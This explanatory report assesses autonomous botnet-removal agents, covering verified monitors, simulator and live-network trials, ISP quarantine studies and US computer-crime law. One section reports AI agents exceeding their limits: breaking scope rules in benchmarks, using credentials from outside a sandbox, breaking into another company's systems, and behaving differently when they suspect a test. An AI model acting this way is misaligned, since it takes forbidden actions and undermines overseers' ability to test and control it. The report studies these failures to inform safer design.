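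A program with a proof of correctness can still have bugs outside what was proved. One example is CompCert, a compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a processor. Fisher and colleagues describe a testing project that found 325 bugs in C compilers, including some in CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in a part that its proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware. The project found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler, but about six processor-years of testing found none of these in CompCert's middle stages, which the proof covered.

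The percentage of lines verified is therefore a poor measure of safety. Even seL4 might miss the 95% target, because its start-up and assembly code, which its developers review by hand, make up roughly 13% to 15% of the kernel. The exact share depends on whether the usual figure of 10,000 lines already includes the start-up code. An agent with 10% of its code verified could be safer than one with 95% verified, if the 10% includes a well-isolated monitor and the other agent's monitor is in the unverified 5%.

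The HACCS target also left out some of the riskiest code. It applied to the teams building the agents. DARPA set no verification target for the exploits and the means of disabling implants, which other teams supplied, although these parts affect the owner's device most. Keromytis suggested that agents could learn to navigate networks from human operators. A learned planner's choices depend on numerical weights, not lines of code, so a team could verify 95% of the lines without verifying how the agent chooses its route.

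### Verified limits for AI agents

Several research groups have recently built verified monitors for AI agents that use software tools. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes one written in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. The monitor checks each proposed action against a formal policy and refuses it if evidence is missing. The researchers proved that the monitor allows only actions that satisfy the policy. This guarantee, much like the one for the two-rule agent, assumes that the monitor receives accurate information and that every important action goes through it.

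Sankar and colleagues tested five AI models on simulated customer-service tasks. Without the monitor, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions that changed customers' records or other data, and with it they carried out none. When the monitor's refusals included an explanation, the agents completed 70.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% without the monitor.

Stricter limits reduced the agents' usefulness much more. In a second test, the agents faced malicious instructions and had no permission to change anything. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%, but the agents completed only 12.5% of legitimate tasks, down from 53.1%. A removal agent would face a similar trade-off, because it has to change something to disable an implant.

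The customer-service test also suggests how much a formal policy can miss. The researchers formalised only the rules that a monitor could enforce. An AI judge using the full policy in ordinary English flagged violations in 9.7% of episodes without the monitor and 5.6% to 6.5% of episodes with it. Some of the violations flagged with the monitor running may be the judge's mistakes, but others may be real violations of rules that the formal policy left out.

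Some rules depend on earlier actions. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an attacker can steer an agent through a harmful sequence of steps that each look ordinary. Sankar and colleagues' policies can therefore require that one event happened before another, or that a condition has held since an earlier event. A removal agent's policy could require a fresh identity check before each action.

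Other systems check what an action does before making its effects permanent. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable copy of the computer's files and holds back its network requests. It keeps the changes and sends the requests only if the policy allows them. On two sets of coding tasks, it blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other.

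Tether would be hard to adapt for a removal agent. It relies on the host computer's kernel and doesn't cover attacks on it, but the implant may already control an infected camera's kernel. An exploit also acts on a second device, and a disposable copy of the first device's files can't show how the second will react.

Human approval has a similar limit. *Agenra* (2026) describes a verified monitor that checks whether a required approval exists and makes sure the agent uses it only once. The monitor doesn't check whether the reviewer made the right decision, so a mistaken approval could let a removal agent enter the wrong device without breaking any rule.

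### AI-written proofs

Proving software correct used to take a lot of work. According to Fisher and colleagues, the seL4 microkernel took two person-years to design and write and another 11 to prove correct, not counting nine spent on research and tools. The proof is about 48 times as long as the code. At the same rate per line of code, verifying 95% of a 20,000-line agent would take about 21 person-years, while verifying a 500-line monitor would take about seven person-months. The rate may not apply to other software, but the comparison favours verifying a small monitor first.

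AI systems now do much of the work of writing proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes a proof, submits it to the proof assistant Coq, and revises it if Coq finds an error. A proof counts only if Coq accepts it, so nobody has to trust the agent's reasoning.

AI agents can also write the software itself. In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026), AI agents under human supervision wrote a compiler and its proofs. The researchers still tested the compiler, focusing on parts such as its unverified text interfaces and the definition of what each instruction should do. Other AI agents then repaired the code and the proofs.

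This makes the final HACCS target much more realistic than it was in 2017, but someone still has to decide what the specification should be. AI can help to draft one, as it did for Sankar and colleagues, but they had to review and correct the draft by hand. A proof assistant can't check whether a rule expresses what its author meant. It would accept a proof that the monitor enforces the faulty address pattern from the earlier example, which covered 66 possible devices instead of one. A simple test with a neighbouring address would expose the mistake.

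## What have tests of autonomous agents shown?

Proofs do not show how an unfamiliar camera will react when an agent enters it, so developers have to test this. Finding no failures is reassuring only if they run many tests in conditions like those in the homes the agent will enter.

### What a clean record can establish

Suppose an agent harms a device in a fraction *p* of the homes it enters. The chance that it completes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate compatible with zero failures at 95% confidence. For more than about 30 trials, this rate is close to 3/*n*.

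DARPA's targets for HACCS were 10 simulated networks in the first phase, 1,000 in the second and 10,000 in the third. The table shows what completing each phase without a failure would establish if every network contained one infected device.

| Simulated networks | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures | Failures in 500,000 devices at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | About 130,000 |
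| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 1,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 150 |

Lowering the last figure from 150 devices to one would take about 1.5 million trials without a failure. One failure in the 10,000 trials would raise it to about 240.

Keromytis listed "success rate and speed in navigating topologies" as a measure of progress for HACCS, but set no limit on failures. By that measure, an agent could count as a success even if it wiped a camera's settings while disabling an implant. Keromytis did, however, tell bidders that precision was an important part of safety.

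The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. A program that generates 10,000 networks from 50 templates may produce 200 near-copies of each. If the agent always behaves the same way on copies of one template, the testers have effectively run only 50 trials, and the highest failure rate compatible with the results is about 6%, or 29,000 devices.

Simulated networks can also omit the homes where failure is most likely. Suppose one home in 5,000 has a device that the agent always crashes. A botnet of 500,000 devices in separate homes would include about 100 such homes. A representative simulation of 10,000 homes would include about two, but if its designers don't know about the device, it will include none. DARPA did not want to pay for a new large test environment, although it would favour a bidder who already had one. It also hoped to test in real conditions "as opportunities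 arise".

### Agents trained in simulators

The best evidence on whether simulated trials resemble real networks comes from research on related agents that defend an organisation's own computers. Researchers usually train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries many actions and learns from rewards and penalties. Most training takes place in simulators because training on a working network would be slow and dangerous.

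*CybORG* (Standen, Lucas and colleagues, 2021) described a training system in which the same agent could run in both a fast simulator and an emulator, a set of virtual machines running real operating systems and software. The researchers trained 21 attacking agents in the simulator, then ran each one ten times on a small emulated network. The agents succeeded in 139 of the 210 runs. Nearly half of the agents succeeded every time, but four never did.

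Other researchers can't easily repeat that comparison. *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the public version of CybORG contains only the simulator, and that its developers have stopped work on the emulator.

CybORG is the basis of the CAGE challenges, a series of public contests for defensive agents. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes the first three. Two involve a small company network, and one involves a group of drones. In the second challenge, CAGE 2, the defender can watch for intrusions, set up decoys, remove malicious programs or restore a machine to a safe state.

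Removing malware in CAGE 2 is much simpler than removing it from a camera. The simulator describes each machine to the agent in four bits, two for the kind of activity on it and two for how far the attacker has compromised it. Those bits can't represent a camera losing its settings or running short of memory, so even a perfect record in CAGE 2 wouldn't reveal an agent's side effects.

The simulator has also had bugs. According to *CybORG++* (2024), several of the defender's actions in CAGE 2 did not work as intended, and the defender sometimes received no sign that an attacker had broken into a machine. Agents trained in CAGE 2 may have learned to work around these bugs.

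*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) audits the fourth challenge, where a team of agents defends a larger network. Agents lose points when simulated users can't work, when services go down and when the attacker achieves its aims, so a score closer to zero is better. The researchers re-ran the two standard defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, and got scores close to the published ones.

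They then changed the attacker so that it used the same set of actions but gained full control of machines sooner and spent more of its time doing damage. KEEP's average loss rose from 187 points to 1,116, and H-MARL's from 136 to 843, about sixfold in each case. The scores against the original attacker were accurate, but they did not show how much worse the agents would do against the changed one. A botnet's operator can also change an implant's behaviour, and has a reason to do so once removal agents appear.

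Small differences in CAGE 4 scores are weak evidence that one defender is better than another. Rice and colleagues found that the scores of two identical copies of a defender could differ by up to 14.9 points on the same 100 simulated attacks, because the defender chooses its actions partly at random. First and second place on the challenge's leaderboard are only 4.65 points apart.

They also found that the simulator silently discards any command sent to an agent still busy with its previous action. If the command was to restore a machine, the simulator deducts a point anyway. A researcher who counted commands would therefore overestimate how many machines the agent had restored. Testers of a removal agent could make the same mistake if they relied on its command log without examining the devices.

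### Moving from the simulator to other networks

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) divides the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. The simulated network may differ from the real one, and researchers may have set the agent the wrong task, for example by rewarding the wrong things. An agent can also learn to exploit quirks of the simulator and then perform badly and unpredictably elsewhere.

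Even moving an agent from one simulator to another can greatly reduce its success. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) trained an attacking agent that won 99.1% of its games in one simulator but only 47.4% in a second, although they had translated the second simulator's descriptions and actions into terms the agent knew. When they added a learned translation, the gap narrowed because the agent did worse in the first simulator, winning 60.5% of its games there and 45.2% in the second.

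The learned translation helped much more in a third simulator, where it raised the win rate from zero to 100%. But that rate was measured over only 20 games, so the true failure rate could be as high as 14%. Saika and colleagues left full tests on emulated networks to future work.

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) ran a much more realistic test in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. They trained defenders in a simulator and then moved them, without retraining, to a network of 37 virtual machines running Windows and Linux. In each two-hour run, an automated attacker tried to take over the machines, and in some runs simulated employees also exchanged email, opened files and logged in remotely. A defender could shut down a machine or cut it off from other parts of the network.

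The researchers ran 134 of these two-hour episodes. They penalized each defender for machines the attacker took over and for machines the defender put out of use. The table shows the average total penalty with simulated employees present, so lower figures are better.

| Defender | Attacker heading for one target | Attacker exploring widely |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 2,956 | 2,875 |
| No defence | 2,883 | 10,875 |
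| Agent trained with some false alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Fixed rule that acts on every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Agent trained without false alerts | 13,205 | 14,270 |

Against the attacker with one target, doing nothing cost less than using any of the automated defenders. The better agent reduced the cost of the attack from 2,883 to 1,655, but its own shutdowns and blocks cost 4,157. It would break even only if damage from the attack counted about 3.4 times as heavily. The agent was worth using only against the attacker that explored widely.

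Most of the unnecessary shutdowns came from mistaking ordinary work for an attack. With no employees present, the better agent's total cost against the attacker with one target was 3,214, a little over half of what it was with employees present. Training with false alerts had made this agent more cautious. It chose to wait 94% of the time, compared with 85% for the agent trained without them.

The human figures come from only five people, and the results depend on how heavily the researchers weighted each kind of harm. Still, every test of a removal agent should include a comparison with doing nothing. That comparison would probably be less favourable to a removal agent, because these defenders had monitoring software on nearly every machine and a removal agent would have to work without it.

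*Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023) describes a system that automatically generates a simulator from data collected on an emulated network. Agents trained in the simulator then worked on that emulated network without losing performance. The agent in *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) builds an internal model of how a network behaves instead of using a separate simulator. It collects experience for the model on an emulated network that runs real software, and does most of its learning inside the model.

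Both methods need prolonged access to the target network or a good copy of it. A company can provide that for its own computers. The developers of a removal agent can copy popular cameras and routers, at least where they can get the devices' software to run, but they can't copy half a million home networks they have never seen.

### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

If tests can't cover every home, an agent could at least stop when it meets conditions unlike those in its training. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024) built a detector for such conditions in CAGE 2. They ran a trained defender for 10,000 episodes of 100 steps against each of two attackers and recorded which network states followed each combination of state and action. During later runs, the detector raised an alarm whenever a combination led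 to a state that had never followed it in the recorded runs.

When the attackers had not changed, the detector raised false alarms in 15 of 1,000 new episodes with the first attacker and 1 of 1,000 with the second. A slightly stricter setting, which also rejected transitions with a probability below one in 100,000, flagged all 1,000 episodes with the first attacker and 782 with the second. The less strict setting is therefore the useful one, and it treats a transition as familiar even if it occurred only once in a million training steps.

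The detector also flagged an attacker's change of strategy partway through at the next step. The alarms stopped within a step or two if the defender then restored the affected machine and switched to a policy trained against the new strategy, but continued if it had no such policy.

Samaddar and colleagues tested the detector only in simulation, where few distinct states occurred. Real homes vary so much that a detailed record of past visits would contain almost no exact matches for a new home, so the agent would stop in nearly every home. A coarser description would make more homes look familiar, but it could leave out an important detail, such as the camera's software version.

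An agent also needs a safe response to an alarm. Restoring a company's machine from a clean copy is reasonable if one exists. But a factory reset of a stranger's camera would erase the owner's settings, so a removal agent should undo its temporary changes and leave the device.

### A trial on a live university network

Lin and colleagues tested AI agents on the real university network mentioned earlier rather than in a simulation. The network included embedded systems and other small connected devices. They compared ten security professionals with six existing agents and their own system, ARTEMIS, in which one AI model directs a changing set of sub-agents. The task was to find and demonstrate vulnerabilities so that the university could fix them.

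The better of two ARTEMIS versions came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of the 11 vulnerabilities it reported were real, compared with six of 11 for the other version. Eight of the ten professionals made no false reports.

ARTEMIS mistakenly reported that it had logged in to a system with a default password. The login had failed and the server had sent the agent back to the login page, but with a code that normally means success. A removal agent that made the same mistake could report that it had cleaned a camera it had never entered. Its operators would need separate evidence of removal, such as the end of the camera's botnet traffic.

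Lin and colleagues saw no out-of-scope or unsafe activity from any person or agent. They had decided in advance that out-of-scope activity meant activity on any system outside 12 listed parts of the network, and that unsafe activity included outages, locked accounts and permanent damage to data. An observer could stop an agent by ending its program, shutting down its computer or cutting the computer's connection.

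This is the most realistic test described here, but it is small. Two of the existing agents refused the task and another got no further than early scanning, so agents did substantial work in only five sessions. Finding no problems in five sessions is compatible with a true problem rate of up to 45%. The university's staff also knew about the test and manually approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked.

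Having people watch every visit in a botnet cleanup would be even less practical than the two-minute reviews considered earlier. At two hours a visit, 500,000 homes would take a million hours, which is about a year of full-time work for 500 people.

A test of an AI model may not apply to an agent built on it. The two agents that refused ran on models that ARTEMIS also used, yet ARTEMIS never refused. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the software and instructions around the models. Developers would therefore have to test the complete removal agent, and test it again after changing any part of it.

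### Do AI agents stay within their limits?

An agent built on a language model usually receives its limits as written instructions. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models obeyed such instructions while looking for flaws in web applications. It used 30 tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking the rules. In one, the agent had to check whether an ordinary account could read a restricted support ticket, but it was not allowed to change who owned any ticket. The attempt to read the ticket failed, but the agent could find an internal function that would reassign the ticket to its own account.

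Each model attempted each task three times without limits, to measure its ability, and six times with limits. Completing a task under the limits proved a violation, because the only route to the answer was forbidden. Another AI model checked the records of the remaining runs for forbidden actions that had not led to an answer.

| Model | Tasks completed without limits | Runs that broke the limits | Estimate after correcting for grading errors |
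|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 30% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 66% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 68% | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 45% | 39% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54% | 35% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44% | 39% | 33% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12% | 13% | 4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12% | 24% | 17% |

The correction is needed because the grading model was too strict. An expert who graded 100 of the same runs without seeing the model's verdicts found no violations that it had missed, but cleared 14 of the 50 runs it had flagged. Even the corrected figures are high for most models. A model's ability also did not determine how well it obeyed the limits. Opus 4.8 was more capable than Sonnet 4.6 and broke the limits less than half as often. The two weakest models look better partly because they rarely got far enough to have to choose whether to break the limits.

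Caldwell and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound, since most real tasks can be completed within the rules. This is less reassuring for a removal agent, because cautious rules will often leave it no permitted way to disable an implant, as with the camera in the hypothetical home described earlier. In such cases, the agent should leave the implant running.

Checking only the outcome would have missed most of the violations. The agent completed the task in 227 of the 558 runs counted as violations. In another 46, it got the answer through a forbidden action but never submitted it. Similarly, finding a camera free of malware wouldn't show whether an agent had reached it through the household's storage device, so testers need a record of every action.

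Stricter wording made no consistent difference to the violation rate. Half of the limited runs used a short informal message and half used a formal document with numbered rules, and the overall rates were similar. The researchers recommend technical containment and monitoring instead of relying on the wording.

Human approval can also widen an agent's limits by accident. *Beyond Automation* (2026) studied people who used language models to help with authorised break-in tests. In one case, the model found an excluded part of the network and began testing it without being asked. In another, the model listed testing an out-of-scope network as one option, and the person chose it. The model treated the choice as permission and continued even after identifying the network as outside the original limits.

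Results may also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) therefore tests each model in three harnesses, in a total of 6,864 runs on 286 tasks. It also repeats 30 cases three times in every configuration, because an agent that obeys once may not obey again.

Some newer models overstep their limits much less often. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with deliberate gaps that a model could exploit. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

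The fall from 39% to 3.1% is a large improvement, but at the lower rate, an agent that had a similar chance to exceed its limits in each of 500,000 homes would do so in 15,500 of them. A runtime monitor could block many of those actions. The real number could also be lower because few homes would offer such an easy shortcut, but nobody has measured how many would.

Serious violations have also happened outside tests designed to provoke them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) by the evaluation group METR.

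### When an agent suspects a test

An agent that recognises a test may behave differently in real homes, which would make the test a poor predictor. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic said that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

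An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an agent breaks its limits in 1% of runs where it suspects a test and 50% of runs where it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, testers would see violations in about 3% of them (0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 50%). If it suspects a test in only 10% of real homes, it would break its limits in about 45% of them (0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 50%). An agent that breaks its limits 3% of the time, whether or not it suspects a test, would get the same test result.

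Repeating the same test would not distinguish these two agents, because it would only measure the 3% more precisely. Testers could compare runs in which the agent said it suspected a test with runs in which it didn't. In the example, the difference between 1% and 50% would be obvious. But an agent may suspect a test without writing that down, and if it is suspicious in almost every run, there are few other runs to compare.

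Suspicion could also make an agent less careful. Caldwell and colleagues note that their tasks resemble a hacking game, so a model might break rules that it would respect with a real client. Their design can't show which effect is stronger. Researchers run decoy devices that imitate infected cameras, so a removal agent could also make the opposite mistake and take a real camera for a decoy. It might then risk an exploit that it would otherwise avoid.

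### Trials in volunteers' homes

Trials in real homes, with the owners' consent, would avoid many of these problems. The devices would be real, and the agent would have fewer signs that it was in a test. Owners could also report whether a camera still worked a week later, which a simulator can't show. DARPA hoped to test HACCS in real conditions, which could have included such trials, but searches found no public account of any.

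Finding no failures in 3,000 volunteers' homes would put the failure rate below about 0.1%, or 500 in 500,000 devices. This estimate holds only if the volunteers resemble the owners of the other devices. People who rely on a heart monitor at home may be less willing to take part, and owners who know about an infection are more likely to have updated their other equipment. Testers could deliberately recruit some kinds of household, but not the owners of equipment that the testers don't know exists.

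## Could less intrusive methods clean the devices as well?

A removal agent is worth its risks only if it does better than the alternatives, including leaving the device alone. The main alternative is for an internet provider to warn the owner, which DARPA judged too slow and costly for a large botnet. Providers are still well placed to try it. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) found that about 88% of Mirai-infected addresses in data from 2016 to 2018 were in consumer broadband networks.

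### A trial with infected households

Çetin and colleagues worked with a European provider that had several million customers and received a daily list of infected addresses from the Shadowserver Foundation. Between November 2017 and April 2018, they randomly assigned 123 customers with Mirai infections to three groups. The provider quarantined 40, emailed 40, and did not notify the other 43 for two weeks.

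A quarantined customer could reach only 41 approved websites, including webmail, banking and antivirus sites. Any other address led to a page that explained the infection and how to remove it. Customers could end the quarantine themselves by filling in a form, although they lost this option if the infection kept reappearing. Those who did nothing got their connection back after 30 days.

The researchers looked for Mirai's traffic in Shadowserver's reports, on decoy devices, and at about 300,000 unused internet addresses that normally receive little except scans. They counted a customer as clean only if the infection disappeared within 14 days and did not return for another 21. The table also includes three groups from outside the randomised trial. One group was quarantined earlier in 2017 with a less clear notice, and the other two were customers of two other networks that sent no notices.

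| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine (trial) | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email (trial) | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice (trial) | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Quarantine, earlier notice | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| No notice, provider's cheaper brand | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| No notice, business customers | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Quarantine clearly helped, while email made no measurable difference. The groups were small, so the true rates could plausibly be 80% to 97% with quarantine and 60% to 85% with no notice. Most infections ended even with no notice, so a removal agent that cleaned 74% of these devices in two weeks would have done no better than leaving them alone.

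These rates cover only the customers on Shadowserver's list. On a typical day, it included about a tenth as many of the provider's infected addresses as the researchers saw at the unused addresses. Better detection would help a provider and a removal agent equally.

In *Let Me Out!*, Çetin, Altena and colleagues (2018) studied quarantine on a larger scale, with 1,208 customers and many kinds of malware. About two-thirds of customers released themselves, and 71% of these were clean after their first quarantine. Of those who needed a second, 48% were clean after it. The study had no control group, so it can't show how many would have recovered anyway.

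### Why infections disappear and come back

Many infections probably end when someone switches the device off, since Mirai rarely survives a restart. In the trial, about 37% of the infections in the group that received no notice disappeared from the unused-address data within an hour. Business customers probably recovered more slowly because they leave their equipment running.

But a restart leaves the device as vulnerable as before. Çetin and colleagues infected seven devices in a laboratory, restarted them and reconnected them to the internet. The restart stopped Mirai on all seven, but six caught it again, after an average of 2 to 47 minutes, depending on the device. The seventh, a camera, stayed clean for 48 hours. One device's remote-login service refused all logins for 30 minutes after a wrong password, so Mirai's constant password guesses kept it locked out.

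Reinfection was much rarer in real homes. Only five of the 97 customers in the earlier quarantine group reappeared in the infection data over the following five months. Some of the others may have left the device unplugged or changed how it connected to the internet. But most customers who received no notice also stayed clean for at least three weeks, and the researchers could not explain why. Quarantine may therefore explain only part of the low reinfection rate. Mirai's overall activity stayed roughly constant, which suggests that new infections were replacing the ones that ended.

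A factory reset can make a device more vulnerable because it restores the factory password, which the owner then has to change, as with the Ubiquiti routers that the FBI cleaned. But on some routers, a reset improves security by closing ports that had exposed the camera to the internet. The clearer notice therefore told customers to change the camera's password and restart the camera, then reset the router and give it a new password.

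An agent that stops an implant without blocking the route it used to get in achieves little more than a restart would. *AntibIoTic* (2017) proposes a cleaning worm that would secure devices and also keep a list of vulnerable ones so it could re-enter them after a restart. As with Hajime, each re-entry could disrupt the device.

### What owners do when a provider warns them

Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues (2021), in *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications*, repeated the trial in the Netherlands in 2019 and asked customers what they had done. The notice listed five steps: identify the smart devices, change their passwords, restart them, reset the router and change its password. Of the 50 notified customers who answered the survey, 12 had taken all five steps and 46 had taken at least one.

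Two weeks after the notice, 90% of the surveyed customers in quarantine were clean, compared with 51% of those who had received no notice. Email seemed to work better than in the first trial, with 73% clean, but a fault in the provider's mail system left only 11 surveyed customers in that group. Customers whose homes showed signs of other malware were 54% less likely to clean up successfully, perhaps because another infected device was still active.

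Some customers solved the problem without understanding it. In the first trial, about a third of quarantined customers ran antivirus software on a computer, which can't clean a camera. About two in five disconnected a device. A household that disconnected an infected camera would appear clean in the researchers' data, but the owner might have lost the use of a device that a successful removal agent would have left working.

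Quarantine causes problems of its own. Of the 97 customers in the earlier group, 18 said they couldn't work, 13 complained about the disruption and five threatened to cancel their contracts. A quarantine this strict could also cut off a heart monitor or burglar alarm that reports over the internet. A milder version blocks only traffic known to be malicious, which is safer for the household but gives the owner less reason to act.

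Few providers quarantine customers, because it costs money and may drive them away. Noroozian also notes in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* that many exploited devices are the providers' own routers. A provider that manages those routers remotely can update them through its normal system, without using an exploit.

### Implants that survive a restart

Recovery is much slower when the malware stays in permanent storage. *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me* (Rodríguez, Fukkink and colleagues, 2022) compared 228 customers infected with QSnatch, persistent malware that attacks QNAP home storage devices, with 107 infected with Mirai. The average infection lasted 108 days for QSnatch and 19 for Mirai. About 30% of the QSnatch infections were still active after 180 days, but none of the Mirai infections were.

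QSnatch changes the address from which the device gets its updates, so the owner can't rely on the normal update process. QNAP's removal instructions contain 84 actions, which the provider condensed into nine steps.

Much of the delay occurred because owners didn't know their devices were infected. While the provider was changing its computer system, some customers got their first email months late. None of the interviewed customers cleaned a device before receiving a notice. Of the 51 whose dates the researchers could check, 24 had a clean device within two days of the first email, and most of the others needed several emails. More than half of the people interviewed worked in IT, so less experienced owners would probably find cleaning a device harder.

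These results show that persistent implants need outside intervention, but an email is often enough. A removal agent's mistake on these devices could also do serious harm, since a home storage device may hold a family's only copies of its photographs.

### Cutting Sality off from its operator

Defenders can also leave an implant where it is and stop its operator from reaching it. On 31 August 2026 the security company CrowdStrike, the Shadowserver Foundation and police in several countries did this to Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet first seen in 2003. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Sality infected more than 11 million devices over its lifetime. The operation cut off the roughly 15,000 still infected.

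CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes how Sality's network worked. Each infected computer kept a list of "super peers", infected machines that others could reach directly from the internet. Every 40 minutes, the computer checked whether these peers still answered, and it eventually dropped those that didn't. Sality did not verify peers' identities, so any reachable machine that used its protocol correctly could join the network.

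CrowdStrike joined the botnet and made infected computers replace the real super peers on their lists with its own machines. It began with the super peers, because they passed the operator's orders to the rest. Most infected computers were behind firewalls or NAT, where CrowdStrike could not contact them, so it waited for them to contact its machines and then cleared their lists. Police and CrowdStrike also took down the web addresses from which Sality downloaded other malware.

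The operator could no longer send orders or new malware. CrowdStrike expects the isolation to be permanent, because the operator has no practical way to change the protocol on already infected computers. The operation needed no exploit for the owner's software and changed only the implant's own list. It probably posed little risk to owners, although CrowdStrike published no test results.

Changing the peer lists left Sality and the malware it had installed on the computers. For eight years, Sality had mainly installed EggJagger, which replaces cryptocurrency addresses that the user copies with the operator's own. CrowdStrike warned that installed malware was still active, so EggJagger could continue to divert payments. The program files that Sality had attached itself to also stayed infected, and Sality can spread through shared folders and removable drives without the operator's help.

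CrowdStrike could not simply have sent an uninstaller through the botnet, because Sality checks that the programs it receives carry its operator's digital signature. As with Gootloader, the Shadowserver Foundation is working with internet providers and response teams to find and help victims, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

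### When entering the device is worth the risk

| Method | Speed | Coverage | Durability | Risk to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the device alone | Days for many Mirai infections, months for QSnatch | Mostly implants that a restart removes | Uncertain, because the way in stays open | No new risk, but the malware can continue to do harm |
| Email the owner | Often two days for QSnatch, but no clear gain for Mirai | Customers who read and believe the message | Good if the owner closes the way in | Mistakes during clean-up |
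| Quarantine | About a day for half of Mirai infections | Customers of the few providers that use it | 5% reinfected within five months | Loss of internet access |
| Cut off the operator | Fast once defenders understand the protocol | One botnet with a suitable weakness | Can last, but the implant remains | Low, though installed malware keeps running |
| Enter with a removal agent | Potentially minutes after detection | Reachable devices with a tested exploit | Poor unless the agent closes the way in | Crashes, lost settings and other side effects |

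For an implant like Mirai, the evidence favours having providers quarantine infected customers before an agent enters any device. Suppose 500,000 devices are infected and recover at the rates in the first trial. An agent that entered all of them immediately, with the 1.08% risk of disruption estimated earlier, would disrupt about 5,400. About 4,000 of those would have been clean within two weeks anyway. If providers quarantined every infected customer first and the agent entered only the 40,000 devices (8%) that stayed infected, it would disrupt about 430.

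Waiting leaves the botnet able to attack for two weeks, although quarantine blocks most of its traffic while in place. The estimate also assumes that every provider takes part, which is unrealistic. An agent would be most useful where providers don't help.

Entry is easiest to justify when an implant survives restarts, the owner has not responded to repeated notices, and the provider won't act. The agent would also need a well-tested way to remove that implant and fix the vulnerability. If it can't do both, cutting off the botnet's operator may achieve nearly as much with less risk. Entry is hardest to justify when a restart would remove the implant or when the device's failure could hurt someone. No field study has compared a removal agent with notices or quarantine on the same kinds of device, so this ranking is based on separate pieces of evidence.

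Devices whose makers no longer issue updates are difficult for every method. If the only weakness is a factory password, the owner can change it without the maker's help. If the flaw is in the software, neither a notice nor an agent can supply the missing update. An agent could close the vulnerable port, but a factory reset might reopen it, as with the routers in Operation Masquerade. A provider could instead use its own network to block incoming connections to that port. The block would survive a reset without anyone entering the device, but it could interfere with the owner's remote access. Otherwise, the owner has to disconnect or replace the device.

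## Who may authorise entry, and who answers for damage?

Even where a removal agent would work better than quarantine, its operators need a legal right to enter the device. The owner normally gives this right. If the agent is designed to work without the owner's knowledge, its operators must get the right from a court or a statute.

### Why good intentions are no defence

The main US law against breaking into computers is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030). Some of its offences require a bad motive, such as fraud or extortion, but the ones most relevant to a removal agent do not. One of these is intentionally entering a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it, which an agent does as soon as it reads a camera's software version.

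Another offence is to send code that intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Damage means "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs or systems, so a forced restart or a blocked port could count, even if it leaves the device safer. A first offence carries up to ten years in prison if the intentional damage affects ten or more computers within a year, a threshold that a private group cleaning a small botnet would pass within minutes.

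The operators of an agent that chooses its own steps may be liable even for actions nobody planned. Intentionally entering a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss is an offence, even if the damage was an accident. Only people and organisations can commit such offences, so responsibility falls on whoever released the agent. It is less clear whether the operators have "intentionally" entered a neighbour's computer if the agent enters it against its instructions.

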